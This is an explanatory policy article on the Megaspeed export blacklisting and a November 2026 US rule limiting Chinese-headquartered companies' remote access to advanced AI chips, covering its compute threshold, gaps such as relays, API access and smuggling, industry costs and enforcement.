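Megaspeed, a Singapore data center business, is one of the companies suspected of renting chips in this way. Investigators opened a case in 2024, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). In May 2025, they asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of companies it won't supply, and American and Singaporean officials carried out an inspection and interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive at the time, Alice Huang.

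On 23 November 2026, the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List (The Straits Times, *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*, 2026). Sending them anything covered by US export rules now requires a licence, which Commerce will normally refuse. The listing doesn't remove chips the companies already have.

US officials suspect that Megaspeed helped move restricted Nvidia chips into China. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes a separate suspicion that Megaspeed sold Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Smuggling the chips would have broken the law, but renting them out from Singapore or Malaysia was probably legal before November 2026.

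Neither suspicion is proven. Commerce justified the listing by citing a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not state that any diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The American and Singaporean investigations were still open when Liang described the listing in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026).

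Compute providers can be required to verify who their customers are and report certain uses of their services. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring US cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. Providers would also have to report when foreign customers trained large AI models that could be used in malicious cyber activity. Such duties could help identify customers who rent computing power to get around limits on chip exports, though customers might still hide their identities behind shell companies or intermediaries.

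### How the November 2026 rule works

Within days of the resignation, the government issued a rule on renting chips. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so it already applies while the public comments on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027.

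Suppose a Malaysian data center plans to buy chips and rent 1,000 H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of Ostrel, the hypothetical payments company. The rule covers customers headquartered in Macau or in any of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also covers customers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of these places. If Ostrel is, the rule covers its subsidiary even though the subsidiary is registered in Singapore.

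This test is simpler than Anthropic's ownership rule, but it may be easier to avoid because a company can move its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires data centers and chip exporters to look into any direct or indirect ownership or control by people in the covered countries. If Ostrel's founders moved the head office to Singapore, that search should at least raise questions.

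Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers the chips needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data center serving a covered company on a large scale. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it when someone deliberately avoids the facts. A distributor that never asked the Malaysian company about its customers couldn't plead ignorance, though one that asked sensible questions and received convincing lies probably could.

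"Large scale" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance used in US export rules. The total includes linked data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one system. So the Malaysian company couldn't avoid the threshold by putting half of Ostrel's chips in a second, linked data center.

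It is less clear whether computing provided to several customers should be added together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing provided to covered "companies", which suggests that it should, while Wiley refers to computing provided to one entity. A data center that rents 500 H100s to each of two unrelated Chinese companies would be over the threshold on the first reading and under it on the second.

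The rule also covers changes of use. If the Malaysian company buys its chips to serve local hospitals and rents them to Ostrel a year later, it needs a licence to do so. A new owner would need one too, even though it had no part in the original sale. Building the American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't remove the requirement, because the rule has no exception for products with only a small share of American content.

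Data centers that were already serving covered companies above the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs newer chips every year, but much weaker for one that already has all the chips it wants.

A separate rule now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. Commerce sees a higher than normal risk that buyers in these countries will divert chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) explains that chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the companies involved file monthly reports. That exemption doesn't appear to extend to the limit on serving covered companies, so an American cloud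 company in Malaysia would still need a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to Ostrel.

The rule finally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights, and leaves no dedicated export classification for weights. Commerce can still act against a particular model, as it did in its June 2026 order on two Claude models, but a developer that wants to run a closed model in a foreign data center no longer has a general rule on weights to follow.

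### How many chips that is

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For an H100, 989 × 16 gives about 15,800, so the threshold is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

It takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the threshold. Nvidia's B200 can do about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000, so about 330 of them would be enough.

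DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same TPP but slower connections between chips. A cluster of 760 such chips could train V3 in about five months. At 40% of peak speed, it would need a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ operations. The threshold therefore leaves a covered company enough computing to train a model that was impressive at the end of 2024, but far too little to train a frontier model today.

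Total processing performance (TPP) measures how fast chips can compute, not how long a customer uses them. A customer that kept 750 H100s busy for three years would stay under the threshold, while one that rented 800 for an afternoon would exceed it. A limit on total operations would better match the risk from training, but a data center would have to keep a running total for each customer.

### What the rule doesn't reach

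Most of the third-party routes to a restricted model need far less computing than this, or none of the customer's own.

| Use | H100-class chips | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A relay service forwarding requests | None | 0% |
| One copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model | 8 | About 1% |
| Training a mid-sized model on saved answers | 8 | About 1% |
| The cluster DeepSeek reported using for V3 | 2,048 | About 270% |

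A relay only passes text along, so it can run on an ordinary rented server without an AI chip. The 2024 proposal would have affected relays more, because it would have required American hosts to identify the foreign customers renting those servers. But relays are spread over hundreds of host networks, many presumably outside American control, and an operator could pay someone else to pass the check.

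Running an open-weight model takes only a little more hardware. A standard server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, about twice what GLM-5.3 needs. Ostrel could rent one such server to search for flaws in its card terminal, and it could run more than 90 copies of the model before reaching the threshold.

Copying a model's skills can take just as little compute once a lab has collected the answers. A lab training a 32-billion-parameter student model on 800,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each would need about 6 × 10²⁰ operations for one pass through the data, by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Eight H100s could do that in a little over two days. Training a frontier-sized student takes far more compute, so the rule could slow down a lab that depends on rented American chips.

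API access is the hardest case. If the model runs in the United States, no one has exported the chips, so the rule doesn't apply. If it runs abroad, much depends on what counts as giving a covered company "direct or indirect access" to computing power. Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models to ByteDance are the obvious test case. At an assumed $2.50 per chip-hour, 760 H100s cost about $17 million a year. ByteDance is on track to spend $1 billion or more with Microsoft each year, so a small fraction of that spending could exceed the threshold.

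On a broad reading of the rule, Microsoft might need a licence for the chips that answer ByteDance's requests. But Commerce has long held that remote use of cloud software isn't an export, which suggests that no licence is needed. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows this position without entirely overturning it. The government's main stated aim is to stop covered companies from training their own advanced models, which fits rented machines better than API calls. Commerce should clarify whether the rule covers API calls, since the answer affects far more companies than the few that rent whole clusters. A small customer would be under the threshold on either reading.

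Chinese companies can also use data centers inside the United States. *No Red Flags*, an article by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that they may legally build data centers there and use them from abroad. Oddly, Ostrel's subsidiary may therefore be able to rent 1,000 H100s in Virginia but not in Malaysia, though the American government can inspect a data center in Virginia more easily.

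### The Remote Access Security Act

The new rule requires a licence to move a chip or change its use if the chip will serve a covered company. Under the rule's text, logging in does not itself count as an export. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, as treating remote access as an export.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department directly control remote access to chips, potentially including chips that never leave the United States. The House passed it by a large majority in January 2026, but it had not become law by 4 December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation still to come. If the Senate doesn't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

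The Act would also help Commerce defend its approach in court. Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about data centers that already served Chinese companies "contestable". Operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 advice have good reason to object if the government now argues that they needed a licence all along.

### Costs to the industry

Nvidia had started to limit its customers' Chinese business before the rule. It told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). This is a loose limit for a large company. A provider with $1 billion in annual revenue could still have sold $490 million of computing to Chinese customers, enough to rent almost 30 times the rule's threshold at $2.50 per chip-hour.

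The rule had quick effects. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had paused loans. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of that business may resume once companies get licences.

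Part of the burden falls on organisations the American government isn't worried about. A Brazilian university or an Indonesian hospital group that wants its own AI chips now has to wait for an American licence, unless it rents from a company with American headquarters. That gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones, which the affected governments are unlikely to welcome.

### Whether anyone can enforce it

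John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). How much it achieves will depend on enforcement by the Commerce bureau that must now decide the licence applications, and the Megaspeed case isn't encouraging. Commerce put the company on the Entity List 17 months after officials had inspected it. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) cites reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the bureau, and that the bureau delayed the listing for months. Stan quotes an expert at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written.

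The rule also has an exemption that providers will find hard to apply. Covered companies may rent unlimited chips for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays. These systems can run on the same chips as language models, and a provider that rents machines to ByteDance usually can't see which of the two ByteDance is running. The provider has to trust ByteDance or monitor its work much more closely than most contracts allow.

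Smuggled chips are an even bigger gap. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be about a million H100s if each uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Once these chips are in a Chinese company's own building, no provider outside China has a customer to check.

Part of the evidence for indirect trade is that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it went, so a gap would be expected if servers passed through countries such as Malaysia. The statistics also include ordinary servers, but average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 per server from Malaysia and Indonesia suggest that many contained AI chips. The figures are good evidence that the indirect trade is large,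 though they can't show how much of it was illegal. SemiAnalysis also sells data on this market.

Rhodium Group estimates how much computing the United States would have in 2030 for each unit available to Chinese companies:

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | It grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 17 | 5 |
| A deal that lets Chinese companies rent from large American clouds | 5 | 3 |

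In the table, strict enforcement also includes stopping smuggling and ending licences to export Nvidia's H200 chip to China, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the rental rule. Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would push China to make its own chips sooner. If they are right, strict enforcement could move the United States from the left column to the right one, and most of the benefit of enforcement would be lost.

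Commerce will judge licence applications for data centers that serve covered companies case by case, so it could still choose something close to the deal. Egan and Heim's argument gives some support to that choice, because a Chinese company that rents chips from an American provider can lose access to them overnight. The argument is stronger for running models than for training them, because a company needs chips every day to run its products but can keep a trained model's weights after it loses the chips.
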